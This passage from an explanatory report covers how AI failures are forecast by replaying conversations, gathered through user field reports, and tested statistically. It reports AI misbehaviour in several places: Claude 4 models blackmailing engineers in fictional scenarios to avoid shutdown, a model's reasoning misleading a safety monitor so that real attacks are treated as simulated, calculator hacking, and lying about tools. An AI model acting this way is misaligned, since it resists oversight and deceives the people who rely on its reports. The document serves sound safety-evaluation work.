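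The share of mistakes rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. But the judge and the stand-in were both based on GPT-5.4, and a result that looks real to a similar model may still be wrong. The record of the original session also helps less when the new model takes a different route through the task, which is where a new fault might well appear. When the researchers continued GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions, which is some more direct evidence of realism.

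The stand-in also has to reproduce tool failures, such as a brief service outage, because these often lead a model to misbehave. According to a reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors make models suspect they are being tested, in real use as well as in simulation.

### Public conversations for outside testers

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers can't replay them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators had offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published without identifying details.

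The two researchers replayed about 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of five OpenAI models and, because they work at OpenAI, could compare the results with real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were at least 18 months older than the model.

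Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty, probably because doubts that appear only in the reasoning can't be seen in a confident answer.

WildChat is a poor guide to how models behave when they use tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour in agentic work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so the good result for GPT-5.1 is an exception. Testing long or agentic use requires a different source of conversations.

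Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned. They compared their ranking of the models with one based on published scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models with both scores, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

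Such close agreement may mean that ordinary chats show how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults such as hallucination. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Limits of replaying old conversations

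Old conversations do not contain uses that a new model or tool will make possible. Even without new features, behaviour changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, in the median category, the rate of misbehaviour changed more during the life of one model than from that model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They now think replaying only the most recent conversations may be better than replaying a sample from several months.

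The sample also leaves out many users, because the study included only people who allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, programs that connect directly to the model, and conversations with attached files. If the hospital in the earlier example used any of these to summarise its notes, the simulation would miss its dosing errors, however many conversations OpenAI replayed. Outsiders can't check for such gaps, because the real conversations after release are private as well.

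All the rates depend on the AI grader. The same grader scores the conversations before and after release, so a fault it never detects will be missing from both the forecast and the realised rate. The two will agree, and the forecast will seem accurate. Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI traced one poor score in its conventional tests of GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit translating such text.

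Some faults are hard to detect without the chain of thought, which may be becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A chain of thought can also mislead a grader. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

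Rare failures remain out of reach because a random sample seldom includes them. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million replayed conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, a simulation that replays about one million would miss it about nine times in ten. By the rule of three, a developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 100 million real conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day.

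A new kind of misbehaviour may go unnoticed if it appears only once in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would reliably find such misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. If it occurred in one in 10 million conversations, ten appearances would take about 100 million conversations on average. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

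The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated failure rates for the oversampling, much as in importance sampling. This could find rare failures with fewer replays, if something in the old conversations triggers them. Developers still need red teaming and targeted tests for failures that only a new tool or a determined attacker would trigger.

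## Designing a field report and deciding who can send one

People using a model may run into failures that no test or replayed conversation revealed. Their reports are useful only if they contain enough detail to investigate and if they reach someone who compares them with other reports.

### Aggregated individual reporting

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting, a way to organise field reports. The machine-learning conference ICML lists a 2026 version of their paper as *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

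Each scheme covers one evaluated system, which could be ChatGPT, a program that writes up doctors' appointments, or an algorithm that several banks use to decide on loans. The people who can report on it are called the affected population. For ChatGPT they could include users' relatives, and for the loan algorithm they would be the applicants, who never see the software. The organisation in charge of the scheme, called the administrator, collects the reports.

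In a field reporting scheme, people report specific experiences with an AI system, and an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. If certain patterns appear, the administrator acts, for example by restoring an earlier version of the model or telling staff not to use it for a particular task.

Many complaint systems handle complaints individually without looking for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This can settle a customer's problem. Researchers who analysed the complaints together found some worrying patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from such patterns. An AI developer could make the same mistake by answering every user who complains of a forgetful assistant without comparing the complaints.

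Dai and colleagues also argue for such schemes on political grounds, because they think people affected by a powerful system should have a say after its release, much as citizens can object to a government's actions between elections.

In June 2026 they knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Anyone designing one therefore has to borrow from other fields and from small studies.

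### Lessons from aviation and vaccines

In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report hazards and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes names before passing on what it learns. People are more willing to admit a mistake to someone who cannot punish them for it. The regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly.

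The same problem arises with AI at work. A nurse who accepted a wrong dose suggested by the hospital's AI assistant has a reason to keep quiet if her manager will read the report. The hospital could have someone outside her chain of command receive reports and remove names. This would also encourage staff to report near misses, where they caught the error in time. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the systematic near-miss tracking used in mature high-risk industries.

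Vaccine reporting shows how to learn from reports that individually prove little. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), two US health agencies, the CDC and the FDA, jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). A report of illness after a vaccination does not establish that the vaccine caused it, because people also fall ill by coincidence. Analysts look for illnesses reported more often than expected, then investigate those further.

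Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group would have revealed this sooner. A form for AI failures should likewise ask for the few details most likely to distinguish the people affected, such as the language they were using, so that analysts can group reports by them.

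### Who should run the scheme

The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

| Administrator | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, release dates and the model itself | Low; it can ignore or hide bad results | Can change or withdraw the system |
| Customer organisation | Its own staff's use and records | Moderate; it doesn't own the product, but chose to use it | Can restrict use and press the supplier for a fix |
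| Outside body | Little beyond the reports | High, if its funding is secure | Can use publicity or legal pressure |

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback collected by a customer organisation, a large US hospital system that let doctors use software to draft notes from their appointments. Doctors could comment on each draft in the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 55 of the 470 doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or just under 1%. The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and grouped the rest by topic.

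The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medicines. Doctors reported wrong doses, misspelled drug names and poor instructions for gradually reducing a dose. The hospital system could not repair the software, but it could pass these findings to the supplier and warn doctors to check prescriptions in the notes. The comments do not show how often the software made mistakes, because a doctor could correct a note without reporting the error.

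Outside bodies can investigate problems that a developer would prefer to ignore, but they may struggle to get them fixed. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted seeing. It found that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. Outside bodies can also struggle for money, and Dai and colleagues point out that many outside auditors eventually close.

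For most failures, the developer should receive the report first, because only the developer can repair the model. Sending a copy to an outside body makes the report harder to suppress. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that a person can fill in one form and send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases.

### An early experiment with failure reports

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) tested part of this process on image software in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*. They trained a model to tell whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses, and it was more than 99% accurate. They then showed paid online workers some photographs it got wrong and asked them to suggest why. The 163 written answers went into Deblinder, a program that places related words from the reports close together on a map so that developers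 can spot common themes.

Ten people with at least three years' experience in machine learning used Deblinder while the researchers watched and interviewed them. Eight were doctoral students and two worked for software companies. Nine had seen systematic errors in their own models. Using Deblinder, seven suspected that the model had trouble with glasses that had thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected that it had trouble with dark or tinted lenses.

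To check whether such suspicions could improve the model, the researchers retrained it with 673 extra photographs that matched the most common suspicions. At almost every training set size, the retrained model did better than a version given 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses. The extra photographs helped less as the original training set grew.

The workers saw only photographs that the researchers already knew to be failures, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary users would notice such failures. A worker's explanation could also be wrong. Someone might blame clear frames when the problem was that the glasses sat low on the face. Deblinder therefore let developers test an explanation on new photographs, or edit an existing photograph and see whether the model's answer changed.

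Cabrera and colleagues also found that the best question depends on the task. If a model only has to say whether someone is wearing glasses, its error is obvious, so it is more useful to ask people why the model might have failed. If a model writes captions, it can be wrong in many ways, so people should be asked to describe what it got wrong. People's reports on a captioning model showed that it often described standing dogs as holding a frisbee. A chat assistant can also be wrong in many ways, so its form should ask what was wrong with the answer and make explaining the cause optional.

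### What the form should ask

A report should name the product, the model, their versions, and the app or website through which the person reached the model. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, for example, hardly affected people who used Claude through Google's cloud service. If the report also gives the time and time zone, an engineer can compare that time with recent updates and look for other reports from the same hour.

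The form should record the language, any standing instructions, and whether memory or tools were switched on, because two people using the same version of the model can get different behaviour if their settings differ.

A transcript shows how the conversation led to the failure. People who don't want to attach one can give a session identifier, which the developer can use to find the conversation in its logs. FLARE-AI has an optional field for this.

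The form should have separate questions for what the person expected and what happened, because an engineer who doesn't know what the user wrote the day before may not notice that an answer contradicts it. The person should describe what they saw ("it asked for the address again") rather than diagnose the cause ("its memory is broken").

It also helps to know how many times the failure occurred and in how many attempts. A failure that someone saw only once is still worth reporting, but an engineer will investigate it differently from one that happens every time.

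The form should ask directly about harm. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that the multiple-choice feedback menus of AI products always included options about the quality of answers but only sometimes included options about harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put the harm-related options in a submenu or offered only one or two. As a result, users may not realise that the company wants to hear about such problems. The question about harm should include "None so far" as an answer, so that people also report near misses.

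Finally, the form should ask for consent to inspect the data and state who may read the conversation, why, and for how long. Lack of access to conversations slowed Anthropic's diagnosis in 2025.

### A vague post and a completed report

Suppose that a caterer is using a chat assistant to plan a wedding menu. The assistant becomes forgetful when she returns to the conversation after a break. She could post on social media: "Is it just me, or has this thing got stupid? It forgets everything I tell it. Used to be great." Or she could send this report:

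| Field | Caterer's answer |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Phone app, version 4.1; the menu showed the "Standard" model |
| Time | 12 May; started at 09:10 and resumed at 13:40, London time |
| Settings | English; memory on; no standing instructions |
| Transcript | Attached, with guests' names removed; session number included |
| What I expected | It would remember the guest list and the nut allergy that I had mentioned that morning |
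| What happened | The first reply after the break was fine. The second suggested an almond cake, and the third asked again how many guests were coming |
| Does it recur? | Yes, in all three sessions that I resumed after more than an hour, but in none of the four that I finished in one sitting |
| Harm | None so far, because I noticed before ordering. It could have made a guest seriously ill |
| Consent | Staff may read this session for 30 days to investigate the fault, but may not use it for training. They can email me |

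An engineer could do very little with the post. The assistant might be forgetful because the conversation was too long, its memory feature had failed, or a new model was less careful. The report points to the break as a possible cause. The caterer's seven sessions do not prove this, but the engineer can easily test it by reading the session, then leaving a new one idle for more than an hour to see whether the same thing happens. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code lacked such a break and missed a similar fault.

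The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose is instead for reporting incidents to an external body, so it has more questions about the consequences, including the types of harm, the number of people affected and the economic damage. It requires the reporter's name, the system's intended use and the suspected causes. It also has optional questions about the model's architecture and known safeguards, which a caterer could not answer.

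Like the field report, the template keeps observed behaviour separate from theories about the cause. It also has two features that would improve the caterer's form. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, so they don't have to invent a precise answer. They also label each report as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared number links the reports. If the fault happened again the following week, the caterer could add the new session to her first report.

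### Who can send a report

A button beside each answer is convenient for users, but other people affected by the system won't see it, so they need a public web page. The administrator also has to publicise the form. Longpre and colleagues found that even many researchers who look for flaws in AI did not know how to report them to OpenAI or Anthropic.

People who do not use the system themselves will often have to answer "unknown". In the family quarrel, the sister could describe the messages she received and how they changed over the month. She would not know the model's version, and could not give the developer permission to read someone else's conversations. The developer would have to ask the account holder or look for similar reports.

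The right person to ask also depends on the failure. Cabrera and colleagues found that failure reports work best when people can understand both the model's input and its output. A patient might notice that a dose differs from what the doctor said, but a nurse who can read the original note can better tell whether the assistant copied the dose wrongly. The hospital should take reports from both.

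### Objections to relying on reports

People's complaints on social media can reveal new problems with AI even without a separate reporting form. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a system that automatically sorts large numbers of posts about AI. Its analyses cover harms from AI agents, workplaces that adopted AI too early, and people's grief over losing AI companions. The posts also pointed to remedies, such as giving users notice before a companion shuts down.

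Social media mainly draws attention to problems that people share widely. In spring 2025, Reddit users described people who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. The stories reached national magazines, but did not bring the quick public correction that followed the jokes about ChatGPT's flattery. The delusions were probably harder to fix. Dai and colleagues suggest that where people complained also mattered. Likes and reposts on Twitter showed that many people had noticed the flattery, while the Reddit posts were separate personal stories. A reporting scheme can count similar cases even if none of them attracts attention.

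Reports can also be mistaken or malicious. Groups sometimes flood a product with bad reviews, and they could do the same with a reporting form. Honest reports can mislead too. In the study of medical notes, sleep medicine was the second-largest topic, apparently because one sleep specialist had commented so often. An administrator can reduce these problems by counting the people who report a failure as well as the reports, and by checking transcripts against the system's logs. Statistical tests can then help show whether a pattern is real. A false report still wastes an investigator's time, but it should not change the model by itself. Outside bodies are more vulnerable to fabricated transcripts because they usually can't see the logs.

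Long forms discourage people from reporting, but short ones may leave out what an investigator needs. The forms surveyed by Longpre and colleagues ranged from 7 fields in OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 in a form for attacks on AI systems. Their own form, FLARE-AI, requires only 6. The answers to a few yes-or-no questions at the start determine which of up to 30 fields appear. A form inside the product could also fill in the version, time and settings automatically, so the caterer would only have to describe the problem and choose what to share. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form leads more people to report.

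Transcripts may contain medical details, business secrets or information about people who never agreed to share it, such as the guest with the allergy. Removing names may not be enough because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the remaining details can sometimes reveal who someone is. The form should let people send an excerpt or a description instead, and show them exactly what they will share. Some people will report only if they can stay anonymous, but only three of the 12 systems in the survey allowed anonymous reports. The administrator could give anonymous reporters a code for checking on their report and answering questions without revealing who they are.

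Some material should not go into a report. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, because even possessing it as evidence may be illegal. If the case does, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

A more basic problem is that most reports arrive after the harm is done. This matters less when each failure does limited damage and the developer can fix the fault quickly, because early reports then protect later users. Some reports also arrive before any harm, as the caterer's did.

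Field reports cannot be relied on to prevent catastrophic harms, such as those from a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Many people could die before anyone sends a report, and the person misusing the model has no reason to send one.

Reports are also not enough to protect an individual from irreversible harm. If the hospital's assistant gets a dose wrong and the patient dies, a report can at most save later patients. The hospital therefore also needs a safeguard that works before anyone reports a fault, such as automatically checking every dose in the summary against the original note.

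## Judging from reports whether a failure is real and widespread

One report can establish that a failure is real if an engineer can reproduce it. To judge how widespread the failure is, the administrator needs many reports and must have some idea how much people use the system. How long to wait for that evidence depends on the harm. A hospital that receives one credible report of a tenfold overdose should start double-checking doses the same day, but a developer can let complaints about a chatty tone accumulate for a few weeks.

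### Grouping the reports

The administrator first groups the reports by the behaviour people saw, rather than by what they think caused it. "It asked for the guest list again" and "it forgot my daughter's allergy" go in the same group, even if one person blames the memory feature and the other blames a new model. The administrator then counts the reports in each group by version and by setting. A setting is any condition of use that the form records, such as the language, the app, or whether the person had resumed an old conversation.

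Suppose that 60 people report that a chat assistant forgot something they had told it:

| | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation held in one sitting | 9 | 11 |
| Conversation resumed after more than an hour | 2 | 38 |

The number of reports about resumed conversations on version 4.1 stands out. Heavier use of version 4.1 probably doesn't explain this, because the two versions have almost the same number of reports about conversations held in one sitting. An engineer can therefore start by testing resumed conversations on version 4.1.

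Language models can do much of the sorting. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, had a model describe the failures in a collection of coding sessions, then used software to group the descriptions by meaning. This produced 538 types of failure from at most 1,033 failed sessions, or fewer than two sessions per type on average. Groups that small rarely reveal a pattern, so an administrator would need to merge some. The paper suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it.

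It also helps to decide in advance which pattern in the reports will lead to which action. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a hospital finds that its note-writing software keeps making errors in appointments about pregnancy complications. The hospital tells the supplier and gives maternity staff temporary rules for using the software.

### The denominator problem

A count of reports does not show how often a system fails. That also requires a denominator, the number of uses in which the failure could have occurred. Three quantities determine the count:

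number of reports = number of uses × failure rate × reports per failure

If the number of reports doubles, the amount of use, the failure rate, or the number of reports per failure may have doubled. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers telling these apart the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field, because each explanation calls for a different response. A higher failure rate calls for a repair. More reports per failure may be good news, since the developer is hearing about failures that used to go unreported.

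Suppose that reports of an assistant's forgetfulness rise from 40 in March to 80 in April, while the number of conversations rises from 10 million to 16 million. Growth in use explains most of the increase, but reports per million conversations still rise by 25%, from 4 to 5. The assistant may be failing more often, or people may be reporting more readily because the developer moved the report button to a better place. If complaints about unrelated behaviour also rose by about 25% per million conversations, the button is the more likely explanation.

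A developer can count conversations in its logs, but outsiders often don't know the total number of uses, which they need to calculate a failure rate. Santoro contrasts self-driving cars, for which regulators can calculate crashes per million miles, with hiring software. Almost all of the largest US companies use such software, but no regulator tracks how many hiring decisions it influences.

Even with complete records, an error rate depends on the choice of denominator. For AI in hospitals, Santoro lists three options: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responded to its recommendation, and every patient encounter in which it was active. If a hospital records 12 harmful errors in a month with 240,000 outputs, 12,000 decisions and 2,400 encounters, its error rate is 1 in 20,000 outputs, 1 in 1,000 decisions or 1 in 200 encounters. All three rates are correct, but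 two hospitals can compare theirs only if they use the same denominator. Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate does not establish that the AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

### Comparing a setting's share of reports with its share of use

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe a method that doesn't require knowing how many failures go unreported. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of use. If resumed conversations make up 4% of use but 7% of the reports of forgetfulness, the ratio is 1.75. A better report button that makes everyone report more would leave this ratio unchanged.

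The researchers designed the method to detect discrimination, so most of their groups are demographic. But they point out that a group could also be everyone who received the same batch of a medicine. For an AI system, it could be everyone who used a particular version, language or server.

The aim is to find the relative risk, which is the failure rate in a setting divided by the average failure rate. The ratio of 1.75 would equal the relative risk if people in every setting reported equally readily. Because they may not, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, the "reports per failure" in the formula above, as the number of reports, including mistaken ones, divided by the number of actual failures.

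To derive a lower bound on the relative risk, start from the fact that a setting's share of reports divided by its share of use equals its reports per use divided by the average reports per use. Reports per use, in turn, equal the failure rate times the report-to-incidence ratio. Therefore

share of reports ÷ share of use = relative risk × (report-to-incidence ratio in the setting ÷ average report-to-incidence ratio)

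If the report-to-incidence ratio in the setting is at most b times the average, then

relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of use) ÷ b

Suppose people who resume conversations over-report by at most 25%, so b is at most 1.25. The relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so resumed conversations fail at least 1.4 times as often as the average conversation.

An example with counts gives the same result. If a million conversations contain 10,000 failures and produce 500 reports, there is one report for every 20 failures. In this example, 40,000 of the conversations are resumed ones, and they produce 35 of the reports. If people in resumed conversations report failures at most 25% more often than average, or at most once for every 16 failures, the 35 reports represent at least 560 failures. Resumed conversations therefore have a failure rate of at least 1.4%, compared with 1% overall.

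The method finds settings where a failure is more common than average, so it can miss a failure that is equally common everywhere. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 affected almost everyone, so it might not have stood out in any particular language or type of conversation. Comparing versions could have revealed it, but only while some people still had the old version.

### Testing repeatedly as reports arrive

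When there are few reports, a setting's high share of them may be due to luck. A setting that produces 4% of reports in the long run will produce seven or more of the first 100 about 11% of the time. The administrator will also want to check again whenever new reports arrive, and each check is another chance to mistake luck for a pattern, so a standard test's 5% risk of a false alarm applies only if the administrator checks once.

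To allow repeated checks, Dai and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, each time a report arrives, that it comes from the suspected setting. With a moderate bet on a setting that has 4% of use, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.48 if the report comes from that setting and shrinks by a factor of 0.98 if it does not. If the setting produces only its fair share of reports, the average factor is

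0.04 × 1.48 + 0.96 × 0.98 = 1

The game is then fair. According to a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. An administrator who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, even after checking every report.

The general formula for the factor is

1 + λ(x − βs)

Here s is the setting's share of use, and x is 1 if the report comes from the setting and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet is λ, which was 0.5 in the example. The test establishes that the setting's share of reports is more than β times its share of use, where β was 1 in the example. Dai and colleagues adjust λ after every report so that the money grows quickly when the excess is real.

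If seven of the first 100 reports come from resumed conversations, the gambler has only about $2.40. If the share stays at 7%, reaching $20 typically takes about 350 reports. An administrator who watches many settings has more chances of a false alarm, so they must divide the permitted risk by the number of settings. With 20 settings, the gambler must reach $400, which takes about 700 reports in this example, only twice as many as with one setting.

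An alarm with β set to 1 shows only that resumed conversations produce more than 4% of reports. To establish the worked example's ratio of 1.75, the administrator has to run the test with β set to 1.75 and observe a share somewhat above 7%. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it to see how severe the problem is. This kind of test remains statistically valid when the same reports are reused.

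### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the US vaccine reporting system received them. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% risk of any false alarm. They set β to 2, assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. Under that assumption, a group with more than twice its share of reports must include some real cases.

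The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. With β set to 3, it flagged the men on April 5 and the boys on May 15. The researchers also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. In about 80 of those orders, the test with β set to 2 flagged at least one group within the first 100 reports.

The researchers knew in advance which illness to look for, although doctors' published case studies could have suggested it in early 2021. They had to estimate how many people in each age and sex group had been vaccinated, because the government data gave separate figures for age and for sex.

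The second trial used data on 2019 US mortgage applications to three large lenders. It counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were at a healthy level relative to their income, and it covered 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No reporting scheme existed for these refusals, so the researchers simulated reports from refused applicants. In one simulation, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In another, every refused applicant reported. In a third, those with the worst finances were the most likely to report. The third would be the most misleading, because most of its reports come from people who did not suffer the harm.

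The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orders of the reports:

| Who reported most | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.8) | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
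| Applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In every simulation, the flagged groups had a much higher risk than average. Misleading reports triggered the alarm earlier, but the groups flagged tended to be less severely affected. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26, which is a practical reason to start with a low value. Small groups also take longer to flag than large ones with the same relative risk, so a fault confined to a rare language may take a long time to detect.

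### What fails if the reporting assumption is wrong

The limit on false alarms applies only to a setting's share of reports, not to whether the reports reflect failures. If people who resume conversations sent 75% more reports per failure than average, that would explain the whole ratio of 1.75, and resumed conversations would be no worse than others. If they sent twice as many reports per failure as average, the true relative risk would be 1.75/2, or about 0.9, and resumed conversations would be slightly safer than average despite being flagged.

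Under-reporting, by contrast, can hide a high failure rate. If people in one setting send half as many reports per failure as average, failures there can be twice as common as average without the setting producing more than its expected share of reports.

The mortgage simulations contained large errors of this kind. When applicants with the worst finances reported most, one group had a report-to-incidence ratio 2.7 times the average. If a group over-reports by that much, an alarm at a β of 1.8 guarantees only that its relative risk is at least 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. The flagged groups actually had an average relative risk of 1.76, but an administrator without the lenders' data could not have known that.

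The same paper's faster test, which has only an approximate false-alarm guarantee, did much worse in one case. With β set to 1.6 and the same misleading reports, it flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05. The average was 1.47 with β at 1.4 and 1.58 with β at 1.8, so the failure was not consistent, but it shows why acting on an alarm alone is risky.

Nobody can work out b from the reports alone. An administrator with access to the logs can estimate it by counting the failures in a random sample of conversations from each setting and comparing the counts with the reports. Without logs, it is safer to calculate the relative risk for several values of b and check whether the conclusion still holds.

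The test also depends on reports being independent and on the setting's share of use staying constant, and neither always holds in ordinary use. A popular post urging Portuguese speakers to complain could produce hundreds of reports at once. The share of use can also change, especially while a new version is replacing an old one. A version that had 4% of use on Monday may have 60% by Friday, so the administrator has to compare each report with the share of use at that time.

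### Confirming the cause

An engineer can use an excess of reports to decide where to look, and must then reproduce the fault, which may take several attempts. If the assistant forgets something in one resumed conversation out of five, the engineer needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The engineer should also try the same conversations without the break. If the assistant forgets just as often, the fault must be a different one. After removing the suspected cause, the engineer needs at least 14 attempts without a failure, since two or three successes could easily be luck.

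If a release contained several changes, engineers can remove them one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt. When there are many changes, removing half of them at once is quicker. If the fault persists, its cause is among the remaining changes, and engineers then remove half of those. This method finds one faulty change among 16 in four rounds. If two changes each cause the fault, removing one leaves the other in place, so engineers have to test again after every repair.

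Finding a cause in a model's training is harder because each experiment requires training another version. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: the training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap.

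The researchers trained experimental models on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved. Better safety data greatly reduced the misbehaviour, and further training with rewards also reduced it instead of adding to it. They concluded that the misbehaviour came mostly from a gap in the safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so the model had not learned how to behave when it could act on its own.

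Rolling back to the previous version protects users before anyone knows the cause. If complaints stop after the rollback, the withdrawn version was probably at fault, but complaints can also fade because people give up or news coverage ends. For a fault that is not dangerous, a developer can get better evidence by first restoring the old version for a randomly chosen half of users. Both halves use the system about equally and have similar reporting habits, so a clear difference in their reports points to a difference in failures. This avoids the denominator problem, but it leaves half the users with the faulty version for longer.

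### Turning reports into tests

Once engineers understand a fault, they can turn the reports into a test to run before every later release. For the caterer's report, they could give the assistant a guest list and an allergy, resume the conversation after the same kind of break, and ask for several menu suggestions. They should replace names and other personal details with invented ones.

Passing this test does not show that the repair works for other people. For example, Kutasov and colleagues tried to train the blackmail out of Claude Sonnet 4. In their tests, the model could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant did not take the harmful option. This reduced the rate only to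 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

Training on cases similar to this test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The training also made the test less useful for detecting the underlying problem, and a developer who looked only at the test would have considered the problem almost solved.

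Another set of training examples worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The examples were quite unlike the test, because the model never had to resist a temptation itself. They produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audits.

Anthropic saw a similar contrast in models it released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, while Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

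Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. But it is hard to know whether a problem is narrow. If the hospital's assistant misreads 2,5 mg in Portuguese notes, its developer might train it on examples of Portuguese doses and see the error disappear. The assistant might still misread doses in German or French notes, which also use decimal commas, or laboratory results in Portuguese.

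The developer should therefore keep some reports out of the repair work and use them only to check the result. It should also write tests that differ from all the reports in a way that should not matter, such as the language or the medicine. A repair can also cause new failures, such as making the assistant refuse to summarise any note with a comma in a number, so the developer has to rerun the usual tests of ability.

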